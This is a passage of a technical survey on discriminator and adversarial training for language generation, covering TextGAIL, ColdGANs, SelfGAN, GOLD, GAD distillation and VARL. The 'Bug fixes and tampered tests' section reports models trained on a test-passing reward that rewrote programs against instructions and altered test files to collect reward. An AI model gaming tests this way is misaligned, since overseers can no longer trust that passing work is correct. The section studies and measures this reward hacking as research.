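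The TextGAIL paper reports a temperature sweep with three random starting points for each model. TextGAIL had a clearly better trade-off between BLEU and Self-BLEU than MLE on captions, but there was no significant difference on news. The paper suggests this may be because the discriminator's feedback is less reliable for longer sentences. Dataset size may also play a part, since there were 10,000 training captions and nearly 280,000 news sentences. With so few captions, MLE training overfits sooner, and a discriminator pretrained on general English might make up for some of the missing data.

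Human judges did not confirm the advantage on captions. For each dataset, Wu and colleagues asked five people to compare each of 100 pairs of sentences, one from each model:

| Dataset | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred MLE | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |

The difference on captions could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to choose consistently between two sentences on unrelated subjects, which would hide a small difference in quality. Pairwise comparisons also cannot measure variety, on which TextGAIL had the better BLEU scores.

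## Summaries, questions and stories: tests with pretrained models and human judges

On unprompted text, raters had to choose between sentences on unrelated subjects. A prompt makes the comparison easier because both models respond to the same article or story. It also makes the difference between the two training methods clearer. For example, a system might be given a paragraph on Braddock's march to Fort Duquesne and have to write a question whose answer is "1755". People could ask when the expedition set out or in which year the troops marched, but the dataset contains only one wording. As with the frisbee captions, MLE learns only from that wording, while a discriminator can score any question the generator writes.

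Pang and He (2020) argue in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* that users usually need only one good output per input for summaries, translations and questions, though not for creative writing. Most researchers therefore had each model produce a single output per prompt, using beam search or always choosing the most probable word. They compared it with the reference using BLEU or ROUGE, a similar measure that puts more weight on how much of the reference the output contains. A generator that could no longer produce most of the acceptable wordings could still score well.

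The MLE models in these comparisons usually chose the most probable word at each step, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of zero. On questions, an MLE model that Pang and He trained scored higher on BLEU this way (14.13) than when it sampled from its 20 most probable words (10.08). Lowering the temperature therefore cannot explain a GAN's gains here as easily as it did on news sentences.

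### Sampling close to the most probable text

As noted earlier, Scialom and colleagues found in the ColdGANs experiments that a discriminator trained on ordinary samples could not recognise the generator's most typical summaries. The reverse also holds. They trained discriminators on summaries from one generator at different temperatures, and measured the average probability each gave to a text being human:

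| Training samples | Human summaries | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Both, and random words | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

A discriminator trained against only the generator's most probable output rates random words as more human than human summaries. Training on all three kinds of sample makes its performance more even but lowers its accuracy on human text. The generator should therefore learn from the same kind of samples as the discriminator, and these should resemble the text users will get. Scialom and colleagues chose as their best a setup that drew 90% of its training samples by nucleus sampling and the rest at a temperature of 0.2, though other cautious setups scored slightly higher on some measures. The reward was 1 if the discriminator classed a sample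 as human and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested this on the SQuAD dataset, which has about 100,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with questions and answers, and on 300,000 news articles with summaries. They started from the T5-small network. On questions, adversarial training with ordinary sampling lowered BLEU-4 from 19.65 to 18.84, while cautious sampling raised it to 20.55. On summaries, ordinary sampling lowered it from 15.94 to 13.23, and cautious sampling raised it to 16.86. The standard deviation over ten runs was below 0.09, far smaller than these gains. The gains were smaller with BART, a stronger pretrained network with 400 million parameters, which went from 22.68 to 23.05 on questions. The theory predicts a smaller gain for a model that fits the data better.

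Three professional English speakers then rated questions from the BART models on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Source of the questions | Fluency | Relevance | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.66 | 4.31 | 4.22 |
| MLE | 3.80 | 4.43 | 4.11 |
| ColdGAN | 4.36 | 4.45 | 4.01 |

ColdGAN's questions were much more fluent than the human-written ones. Scialom and colleagues think this is because people write informally and make grammatical mistakes. If so, the generator did not imitate people closely, since a perfect imitation would include some informal questions. Its questions were also slightly harder to answer from the paragraph, but the difference was not significant.

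ColdGAN's advantage in BLEU grew with the length of the reference question, which could mean that exposure bias affects it less. Its quality gains remain when the MLE model is run at a low temperature, but Scialom and colleagues measured variety only on news generated without a prompt, so any loss of coverage on questions and summaries is unknown.

### Letting the discriminator guide the search

The same group's next system, SelfGAN, does not use a reward at all. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) describes three steps, which repeat throughout training:

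1. For each prompt, search for an output that the generator considers likely and the discriminator considers human.
2. Train the generator by MLE on that output instead of on the reference.
3. Train the discriminator to tell the references from the outputs of the search.

The best version used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from Go programs. It explores many possible continuations, favoring tokens that have led to high discriminator scores or to which the generator assigns high probability, and giving some priority to tokens it has rarely tried. Beam search builds a sentence from left to right and cannot go back, whereas tree search can drop a bad opening. In one example, it abandoned a question beginning with "What" after 16 steps and ended with "How is called the American football game that determines the NFL champion?" The researchers thought this arguably sounded better, but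 it isn't grammatical, so the discriminator's scores are not always reliable.

Guided search also works with a model trained only by MLE, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the search from that of the training. Three professional English speakers rated 300 summaries from 1 to 5. A classifier that none of the models used for training or search also estimated how many summaries were human:

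| Training | Search when writing | Classed as human | Factual consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | Beam | 8.4% | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| MLE | Guided | 11.8% | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| SelfGAN | Beam | 12.7% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| SelfGAN | Guided | 15.3% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Adding guided search to the MLE model made its summaries more coherent and relevant but less faithful to the article. SelfGAN, which trains on the guided outputs, made similar or larger gains with plain beam search and did not lose accuracy. The discriminator was essential, since training diverged when the researchers used the generator's own beam-search outputs as targets. The classifier still recognised about 85% of the best system's summaries as machine-written. SelfGAN took 26 hours to train on summaries, compared with 2 for MLE.

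Scores from the ColdGANs and SelfGAN papers are not comparable. T5-small trained by MLE scored 19.65 on question generation in the ColdGANs paper but 16.5 in the SelfGAN paper a year later, where SelfGAN's best score was 17.5. Differences in data preparation or scoring may explain the discrepancy, so only the gaps within each paper are informative.

Lamprier, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation*, pointed out a weakness in using discriminator scores to choose training targets. Once the generator matches human text perfectly, the ideal discriminator gives every text a score of 1/2. If these scores alone determined the targets, all texts would become equally likely targets and the generator would forget what it had learned. SelfGAN is less extreme because its search also uses the generator's probabilities. Lamprier and colleagues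 made the combination exact, with $q_t$ as the generator after round $t$ and $D_t$ as the discriminator trained against the previous generator:

$$q_t(x)\propto q_{t-1}(x)\,D_t(x)$$

They proved that this method converges to the real distribution if both networks have enough capacity and reach their optimum in every round. For the earlier caption model, which wrote type C 1% of the time instead of 20%, an ideal discriminator would raise type C's share to 2.1% after one round and about 4% after two. In theory, then, the method restores a neglected mode, as long as the sampling finds it.

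In practice, how the samples were generated mattered most. With ordinary samples from the generator, the method scored the same as MLE, 16.5 on questions and 11.5 on summaries. With tree search, it reached 18.0 and 12.4, compared with SelfGAN's 17.2 and 12.3. A version with three billion parameters reached 21.8 on questions, but there is no MLE model of that size to compare it with, so the score is weak evidence about the training method. Like the ColdGANs study, the paper plots variety across temperatures only for unprompted news.

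### Judging an output beside the reference

TextGAIL's paired discriminator is more useful when there is a prompt, because the real and generated texts it compares are about the same thing. Wu and colleagues tested TextGAIL on writing a sentence that uses three given words and on writing the last sentence of a short story. On the first task, replacing the paired discriminator with one that scores each text separately lowered BLEU-2 from 16.23 to 13.72.

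Of the adversarial studies here, this one makes the most careful comparison with MLE. Wu and colleagues swept the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 on both prompted tasks, and TextGAIL's advantage over MLE was more consistent than on unprompted text. For the human comparison, they did not use the lowest temperature because it made the MLE model repeat itself. They chose nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.8, which gave better text. As on unprompted text, five people judged each of 100 pairs:

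| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred MLE | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence from three words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Story ending | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

The difference was significant on both tasks, but not on unprompted captions or news. The raters saw text generated at only one temperature, which the researchers seem to have chosen by looking at the output, so a different temperature might have narrowed the gap.

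Wu and colleagues measured variety by the share of distinct word pairs across all outputs. With beam search, TextGAIL scored 10.0% against 8.7% for MLE on sentences, and 46.8% against 41.1% on stories. This rules out a generator that writes the same ending for every story, but it doesn't show how many different endings the generator could write for a single story. Wu and colleagues stopped adversarial training once TextGAIL's perplexity reached that of the MLE model, so the better quality did not reduce coverage as measured by perplexity.

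The story endings also give direct evidence about outputs that differ from the references. In one story, Ben passes his driving test, calls his father with the news and learns that his father has died in a car accident. The reference ending is "Ben was devastated." One ending from the MLE model contradicts the story by making Ben happy that his father was alive. One of TextGAIL's has him mourning his father, which differs from the reference but makes sense. In another story, about saving for a games console, TextGAIL generated the name "PlayStation 4", which never appears in the training stories and probably came from the general text used to pretrain the generator.

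Wu and colleagues tested whether the discriminator had learned to recognise sensible endings by having it choose between a right and a wrong ending for stories from a separate test. It chose correctly 79.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the MLE model, which chose the ending to which it assigned the higher probability. A discriminator without pretraining scored 51.2%, about the same as guessing. The discriminator had therefore learned something the generator could use, though most of it came from pretraining on general text.

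### Reweighting the references without a discriminator

Pang and He obtained similar gains in quality with a method called GOLD, which has no discriminator and trains only on the references. MLE sums $\nabla\log p_\theta$ over the reference tokens, with equal weight for each. GOLD weights each token by the model's own probability for it and by a reward:

$$\sum_t p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\;Q_t\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

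In the most successful version, $Q_t$ is the sum of the probabilities that a separate MLE model gives to this token and the next few. The first factor has the larger effect. If two reference tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, MLE raises their scores by 0.5 and 0.99, so the surprising token gets the larger update. Ignoring the reward, GOLD raises them by 0.25 and 0.0099, which is 25 times more for the expected token. GOLD therefore learns little from unusual references and concentrates on wordings the model can already nearly produce, although in practice Pang and He set a minimum of up to 0.2 for the weight so that surprising tokens still count a little.

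They compared GOLD with MLE, using BART for both:

| Task and score | MLE | GOLD | MLE perplexity | GOLD perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, BLEU | 20.68 | 21.98 | 5.96 | 7.67 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-2 | 21.28 | 22.09 | 5.41 | 9.60 |
| Very short summaries, ROUGE-2 | 22.08 | 22.58 | 5.07 | 6.85 |

GOLD's outputs were closer to the references than MLE's, even though GOLD gave the references a lower probability. Its perplexity was 7.67 against MLE's 5.96, which makes a ten-token question about 12 times less probable. This is the clearest measurement of lost coverage among these studies. Pang and He accept the loss, partly because the references that GOLD ignores may be noise or outliers. They found no mode collapse on these tasks, and GOLD's summaries contained nearly as many different word pairs as MLE's (18,835 against 19,053, with 23,661 in the human summaries). But they warn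 that in open-ended conversation GOLD might settle on one common reply.

Human judges also preferred GOLD. On 200 questions, they favoured its version 38% of the time and MLE's 28.5%, with the rest tied. The results for summaries were similar, but the judges saw only the reference, without the article, so they were rewarding similarity to the reference. With smaller networks, GOLD still led MLE on questions under every decoding method Pang and He tried, from always choosing the most probable word to sampling from the top 20, so a better decoding method for MLE does not remove the gain. However, they did not plot quality against variety across temperatures.

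Judges also rated 736 questions of different lengths. Quality fell sharply for MLE questions longer than 14 words but stayed fairly stable for GOLD's. Pang and He attribute this to GOLD having less exposure bias, but their simplified training still uses the real prefix from the reference at every position, as MLE does, so GOLD doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. More likely, it makes fewer mistakes because it seldom picks an improbable word.

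GOLD improved BART's BLEU on questions by 1.3 points, and ColdGAN improved it by 0.37. The datasets and settings differed too much to rank the two methods, but a model can clearly gain quality by concentrating on its most probable wordings, without any feedback on text outside the references. Some of the gains from adversarial training may have the same cause.

Other researchers tried discarding difficult references. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) proves that, after a fixed share of the data with the highest loss is removed, the log loss on the rest limits how easily a discriminator can tell the model's text from the remaining data. The approach assumes that bad references have a high loss. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) tested this on summaries, where a bad reference is one that names something absent from the article. The bad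 references had only marginally higher loss than accurate ones, and summaries from models trained with truncation still contained many made-up details. This weakens the case for treating high-loss references as noise.

### A classifier that only reweights samples

In the adversarial systems, a poor result can mean that the discriminator judged badly or that training against it failed. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, separated the two by leaving the MLE model unchanged. They trained a classifier to distinguish real continuations of a text from the MLE model's, and combined the two:

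$$P(x)=\frac{P_{\text{MLE}}(x)\,e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

The classifier's output $E(x)$ is low for text that looks real, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an ideal classifier, $e^{-E(x)}$ is the density ratio, so the combined model matches the real distribution exactly. This applies the earlier idea of folding a distinguisher into a model. To generate a text, the program samples 10,000 continuations from the MLE model, scores them and draws one with probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. In the first example of captions, the seaside caption would have a weight of 4, "Good catch!" a weight of 1/3, and the nonsense a weight of 0.

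Each prompt was 120 tokens of a news article or a novel, and the model wrote the next 40. Deng and colleagues combined the original model with a classifier and compared this system with a larger MLE model that had the same total number of parameters. On news, the larger MLE model had a perplexity of 13.92, and the combined system had about 12.4. In a separate test with smaller networks, raters preferred the combined system's continuation to the original model's for 56% to 59% of 333 prompts, depending on the classifier. The raters showed no clear preference for a larger MLE model over the original.

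The classifier improved both realism and held-out likelihood, whereas GOLD had improved realism but worsened held-out likelihood. The perplexities are estimates because computing $Z$ exactly is infeasible, but they agreed well with the exact calculation for the last token, where one is possible. They also describe the full distribution, while raters read text from a restricted version in which the MLE model could choose only among its ten most probable tokens at each step. That restriction reduces variety, but Deng and colleagues did not measure by how much. They also did not try other temperatures, so a better setting for the MLE models might have narrowed the gap.

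The classifiers that improved quality read the text in both directions, which a model writing one word at a time cannot do. When the classifier read from left to right, like the generator, raters did not find the output significantly better than the original model's. In a longer study, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) found that a generator's own probabilities are a poor guide to its errors. Using these probabilities to tell real news from generated news gave an accuracy of 50.8%, close to chance, while a left-to-right classifier of about the same size reached 88.4%. Reweighting also made the output harder to detect. A separate detector mistook 31.8% of the combined system's continuations for human text, compared with 17.8% of the original model's.

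Bakhtin and colleagues also found that their classifiers had learned to recognise generated text rather than real text. The classifiers rated blocks of random words as more real than human writing. This does no harm when the classifier only chooses among an MLE model's samples, because the model almost never writes random words. But a generator trained against such a classifier could be rewarded for moving towards text the classifier has never seen, and the scores in the ColdGANs experiments suggest the same danger. A classifier can therefore be useful for choosing samples even where training a generator against it fails.

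The classifier can only choose among the MLE model's 10,000 samples, so the output cannot be good if none of them is, and it cannot include a kind of text that the MLE model never writes. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) applies the same method to a diffusion model, with a classifier that separates real text from the model's reconstructions of it.

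## Discriminators in the post-training of large language models

A discriminator cannot add a kind of text that the generator never writes. This matters less for large pretrained models, which already write fluent text of many kinds before adversarial training starts. The groups that returned to discriminators in 2025 and 2026 used them in two ways. Some replaced maximum likelihood (MLE) with a discriminator to train a small model to imitate a large one. Others combined a discriminator with a reward for correct or well-liked answers, to keep the output close to what people write.

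### Imitating GPT-5-Chat

Chi and colleagues call their way of imitating GPT-5-Chat generative adversarial distillation (GAD). They collected answers from GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, to about 200,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and trained five smaller models, the students, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training has five steps:

1. **Warm up.** For one pass through the data, the student trains by MLE on the teacher's answers. The discriminator is a copy of the student that outputs a single score, and it learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
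2. **Sample.** The student writes eight answers to a prompt at a temperature of 0.8.
3. **Score.** The discriminator scores each answer. The training program subtracts the average of the eight scores and divides by their standard deviation.
4. **Update the student.** A policy gradient raises the probability of answers that scored above the average and lowers that of the others.
5. **Update the discriminator.** It trains on eight pairs, each made up of the teacher's answer and one of the student's.

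Steps 2 to 5 repeat for two more passes through the data. For comparison, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned the same students by MLE on the same answers for three passes.

To score the results, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt and then rated that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The student's score is its rating as a percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 means equal quality. If GPT-4o gives its own answer an 8, a score of 49.2 corresponds to a rating of about 7.7 for the student, and 50.8 to about 8.3. These are the scores for the student with 7 billion parameters:

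| Model | Chat prompts | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 48.7 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| Student after MLE fine-tuning | 49.2 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 49.5 |
| Student after GAD | 50.8 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 |

The chat prompts resemble the training prompts. The other three sets come from different collections, and MLE fine-tuning barely helped on them. GAD beat MLE fine-tuning by 0.5 to 2.2 points with all five students on all four sets.

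The GAD student also outscored its teacher on two sets. A perfect imitation would only have matched GPT-5-Chat, so something besides resemblance must raise the score. Length is a likely candidate, since the judge is told to rate the level of detail, among other things. On chat prompts, GAD's answers averaged 414 tokens, compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat and 320 for the fine-tuned student. Chi and colleagues explain that GAD keeps the student's original length while adopting the teacher's style. That fits the other test sets, but on chat prompts the untrained student averaged only 345 tokens.

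People also compared GAD's answers with those of the untrained and fine-tuned versions of three students. In almost all comparisons, they preferred GAD's answer on more than half of the prompts and the other answer on fewer than 30%. So the gain is not just an artefact of GPT-4o's scoring, though people may also like longer answers. The saved version used for each method was the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length, which favours whichever method fluctuates more during training.

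Chi and colleagues also counted the short word sequences that the students' answers shared with the teacher's answers to the same test prompts. The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter student shared more of them than the GAD student of the same size but scored lower (50.6 against 52.1 on chat prompts). The researchers attribute this to MLE picking up the teacher's local phrasing while the discriminator conveys its overall style. Part of the difference in overlap may come from answer length, because their measure falls when an answer contains many sequences that the teacher's answer lacks, and GAD's answers were over a third longer (439 tokens against 319).

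### Other judges and smaller students

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison in September 2026 with two of the students and three judges that Chi and colleagues had not used. This is GAD's lead over MLE fine-tuning, averaged over the four test sets:

| Judge | Qwen student (7 billion) | Llama student (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in the original study | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.5 | 1.1 |
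| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.9 | 1.7 |

GAD is ahead in every case, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, the gap was almost zero between the two Qwen students and largest between the two Llama students. On individual test sets, GAD led in 22 of the 24 comparisons that Ma and colleagues made. Their own version, which also trains the discriminator on older student answers, added another 1.0 to 2.0 points.

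The advantage is less reliable with very small students. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, trained students of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GPT-5-Chat's answers. GAD had a higher average score than MLE fine-tuning in 14 of 16 comparisons, but the smallest student did worse with GAD on chat prompts (42.57 against 43.04). When they instead counted how often the student's answer beat the reference answer, GAD led in eight comparisons, trailed in seven and tied in one. They gave GAD only one adversarial pass through the data, half as many as in the original study, which may have hurt its results. With a different teacher, Doubao-Seed-2.0, GAD's win rates were well above those of MLE fine-tuning.

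### Why a good discriminator can be a poor guide

Cui and colleagues traced part of the problem to a mismatch between how the discriminator is trained and how it is used. It is trained to tell the teacher's answer from the student's, but the student learns from the discriminator's ranking of the student's eight answers.

The discriminator's loss on a pair is $\log(1+e^{s-t})$, where $t$ is the teacher's score and $s$ is the student's. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student has written two answers. If both score 0, the average loss is 0.127. If one scores 1 and the other −1, the average loss is 0.181. The loss curves upwards as a function of $s$, so for a given average score, the loss is higher when the student's scores differ. Training the discriminator therefore favours giving all of the student's answers the same score.

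This seems to conflict with the result that the ideal pairwise score is the logarithm of the density ratio, which differs from answer to answer. That result averages over every answer the teacher might give, so a student answer scores higher if the teacher could also have written it. But these datasets record only one teacher answer per prompt, as with the frisbee captions.

Nearly equal scores within a group are harmful because the training program divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group of two answers, scores of 1.00 and 1.01 lead to the same update as scores of 0 and 2, so random noise can determine which answer gains probability. In a GAD run that Cui and colleagues examined, about 8.5% of groups had a spread less than 15% of the spread of all scores at that step, and this share stayed almost constant throughout training.

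They added a term to the discriminator's loss that pushes the scores in each group towards a bell-shaped distribution, and they enlarged the bigger gaps before updating the student. The scores were then too flat in fewer than 2% of groups. On chat prompts, the score of a 3-billion-parameter student rose from 48.44 to 50.19, and the student beat the reference answer on 45% of prompts, up from 25%. With these changes, adversarial training beat MLE fine-tuning for every student and test set, including the smallest student.

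### Distillation without a discriminator

*SODA* tests whether a discriminator is needed at all. Its method collects one answer per prompt from the student before any training, briefly fine-tunes the student by MLE on the teacher's answers, and then trains it to prefer the teacher's answer to its own old one. This last stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for learning from pairs of better and worse answers. The loss for one prompt is

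$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y^+)}{q_w(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y^-)}{q_w(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the teacher's answer, $y^-$ is the student's old answer, $q_w$ is the student after the brief fine-tuning, $q_\theta$ is the student in training, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the student close to $q_w$. The loss falls if the student makes the teacher's answer more probable than it was at the start, or its own old answer less probable. Both answers already exist, so the student doesn't need to generate any text during training.

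SODA matched or beat GAD's scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. With the 7-billion-parameter student, SODA scored 51.5 on chat prompts and GAD scored 50.8. Training that student on the same hardware took about 4 hours with SODA and 40 with GAD, and SODA used 27% less memory. But the GAD scores are the published ones rather than new runs, and the average lead is small compared with the differences between judges. The comparison also leaves out the 14-billion-parameter student, with which GAD scored highest.

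One SODA experiment bears on the main argument for adversarial training, that a student needs feedback on the text it currently writes. Replacing the student's old answers with fresh ones partway through training made the results worse. One student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5 after 100 steps and to 47.8 after 200. The paper's explanation is that the newer answers are closer to the teacher's, which weakens the contrast. Taking the rejected answers from a different model also lowered the score, to 48.0. These results suggest that a student benefits from learning about its own mistakes, but that a set of them collected once can be enough.

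The method handles off-reference answers poorly because it treats every student answer as worse than the teacher's. This assumption mostly holds when a small model learns from GPT-5-Chat, but the paper predicts that it will fail as students approach the teacher's ability, at around 72 billion parameters. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* raises the same objection to SPIN, an earlier method that also ranks references above the model's own answers. SPIN penalises a correct solution for being phrased differently from the reference, whereas a discriminator can, in principle, give it a high score.

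### What distillation does to variety

These distillation studies measure quality, and none of their main comparisons samples several answers to the same prompt and counts how many are distinct. Ma and colleagues had each student always choose the most probable word, so it could give only one answer to each prompt. *SODA* reports higher "activation entropy", but this measures the spread of values inside the network, and a model with a wide spread could still give the same answer every time.

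There is a theoretical reason to expect GAD to lose variety, because its updates reduce reverse KL when the discriminator is ideal. In the bell-curve test, the adversarial student did concentrate on a few peaks.

Related methods show a loss of diversity in large models. If the teacher's probabilities are available, a student can train on its own answers by minimizing reverse KL directly, without a discriminator. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) compared such a student with its teacher on competition mathematics problems. The next word was highly uncertain (entropy of at least 1) at 18.5% of the positions in the teacher's answers but only 6.8% in the student's.

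*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) separates the effect of the divergence from that of training on the student's own text. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, regardless of the teacher's size or the source of the training text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, an effect two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. Each result comes from a single run.

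GAD probably narrows its students' output for the same reason, but this is an inference from methods that work with exact probabilities. Lower entropy is harmless when a student puts nearly all its probability on the correct next step in a calculation, but it is a loss when the student produces the same riddle every time.

### Stories with a judge's reward and a discriminator

A main aim of VARL, a system by Damani and colleagues, is to preserve variety. Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward makes models better at tasks such as passing software tests, but the reward depends only on success, so VARL multiplies it by the discriminator's score.

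In the story experiment, the "checkable" reward is the judgment of another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which compares the trained model's story with a person's story for the same prompt. The reward is 1 if the judge picks the trained model's story. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by MLE on 25,000 popular stories from Reddit, then continued training it with the discriminator only, the judge's reward only, or both.

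A different judge, GPT-5.5, then compared the results with human stories. It also labelled 200 stories from each model on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. Damani and colleagues used these labels to measure variety and distance from human stories. Variety is the average entropy of the features, which is highest when a model uses all the options for each feature equally often. Distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and people's shares for each option, averaged over the features, and runs from 0 to 1.

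| Training | Win rate against human stories | Variety of features | Distance from human stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE fine-tuning | Lower than before fine-tuning | Higher than with the judge's reward only | Larger than before fine-tuning |
| Discriminator only | Slightly improved | Higher than with the judge's reward only | Small |
| Judge's reward only | Highest, just above VARL | Lowest | Largest |
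| Both (VARL) | 22%, up from 2% | Much higher than with the judge's reward only | Small |

More than half of the stories from the model trained only on the judge's reward had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and that difference alone puts the distance for tone above 0.4. About 30% of that model's stories were overwritten, compared with almost none of the other models'. VARL avoided this with very little loss in win rate.

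The measures treat each feature separately, so a model could score well by using every tone and genre while reusing one plot. The stories also answer different prompts, so the test doesn't show how many different stories a model would write for the same prompt. The test partly measures what VARL trained on, because the discriminator reads short summaries of each story's plot, style and tone, which overlap with the features that GPT-5.5 labels. However, Damani and colleagues did not tune the list of features.

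### Why the discriminator adds variety here

This result looks surprising because text GANs were known for losing variety. The difference comes mainly from the baseline. Researchers compared text GANs with MLE models, whose training already pushes them towards the proportions in the data, while the main comparison here is with a model trained on a judge's reward.

A judge's reward doesn't measure how often a model writes each kind of text. If the judge scores ominous stories highest, the model can get the highest average reward by writing only ominous stories. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) shows this loss of variety in a model that could solve database problems in five styles. After it was trained only for correctness, with a reverse-KL penalty for moving away from the original model, it gave most of its answers in a single style. A forward-KL penalty preserved much more of the variety.

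A discriminator counteracts this because a feature that the model overuses is evidence that the model wrote the text. Suppose that half of a model's stories are ominous and that the judge prefers 30% of the ominous ones and 10% of the others to the human story. Three quarters of the successful stories are then ominous. VARL's discriminator trains only on successful stories, and for these invented figures an ideal one would give the following rewards:

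| Tone | Human stories | Successful model stories | Judge's reward, on average | Ideal discriminator score | VARL reward, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ominous | 10% | 75% | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.035 |
| Other | 90% | 25% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.078 |

With the judge's reward alone, an ominous story gets three times the reward of any other, so the model keeps writing more of them. In VARL, an ominous story gets less than half the reward of any other, so the share of ominous stories falls until it reaches about 18%, where both kinds get the same reward. The discriminator has then undone most of the distortion, but not all of it, because the judge still scores ominous stories higher.

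Damani and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Even with the strongest penalty they tried, the stories were further from human ones than VARL's stories were, and the win rate was lower. They suggest that the penalty works word by word, while tone is a property of the whole story. A story can become ominous through many small changes in wording, each of which adds little to the penalty.

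Training on the model's own text does not by itself preserve variety either. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes a toy problem with two equally good kinds of answer, in which a model learns from its own correct samples. The model collapsed onto whichever kind it had slightly favoured at the start, because that kind supplied more of the samples, and no penalty strength prevented this. The human stories in VARL provide information that this method lacks about how common each kind should be.

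In the one comparison with MLE on stories, the model trained only with the discriminator stayed closer to human stories than the MLE model, whose stories lost coherence and got stuck in loops. Damani and colleagues attribute this to exposure bias, which is plausible because the stories could run to about 2,000 tokens, while the news sentences in earlier comparisons had at most about 50 words. But they report results at only one temperature, and loops often depend on the temperature.

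Adversarial training also started from a model that had learned from human stories by MLE and could write all the common types. The discriminator therefore mostly had to keep the model writing those types, and didn't have to restore any that the model had stopped writing.

### Bug fixes and tampered tests

VARL also keeps bug fixes short. People usually fix a program by changing a few lines. When Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix buggy programs with only a reward for passing the tests, it learned to rewrite them from scratch, despite an instruction not to. VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%, a gain similar to that from the test reward alone, and kept the edits about as small as people's.

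With only the discriminator, the edits were small, but no more of them were correct. The size of an edit is visible in the examples, but judging whether a fix works requires following the program's logic, which the discriminator evidently did not learn to do.

In another experiment, models had to combine numbers to reach a target and return a test file unchanged, but they could earn the reward by altering the test file instead. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the example solutions, about 10% of which cheated in this way. Models trained on the test reward after MLE fine-tuning cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The model trained with VARL cheated 1% of the time, and its share of correct solutions rose from 20% to 60%.

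The figures agree with the density-ratio account at first. If 96% of the model's successful answers cheat but only 10% of the examples do, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating answer a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96), or 0.09, and an honest one 0.96. But the model ended up cheating less often than the examples. At a cheating rate of 1%, an ideal discriminator would score a cheating answer at 0.91 and an honest one at 0.48, which would push cheating back up towards 10%. Instead, the model nearly dropped a mode present in the data. The discriminator also trained on older answers, including those from an early spike in cheating, which may have kept its scores for cheating low. Losing this mode is welcome here, but it would be a defect if the rare 10% were a good kind of answer.

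### Learning to reason from finished answers

For problems that need reasoning, MLE has a further difficulty, which is that the examples usually contain only the final answer. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can reach the same answer $a$ to a question $q$ through many different chains of reasoning $z$, so the probability of the answer is

$$p_\theta(a\mid q)=\sum_z p_\theta(z,a\mid q)$$

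The sum covers every possible chain, so computing it is infeasible. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids it with adversarial training, which needs only samples. Its system, RARO, uses a single network as both generator and discriminator. The generator reasons and then answers. The discriminator, called the critic, reads the question, an expert's answer and the generator's answer, reasons about them in writing, and either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The generator receives a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer and a smaller reward for a tie.

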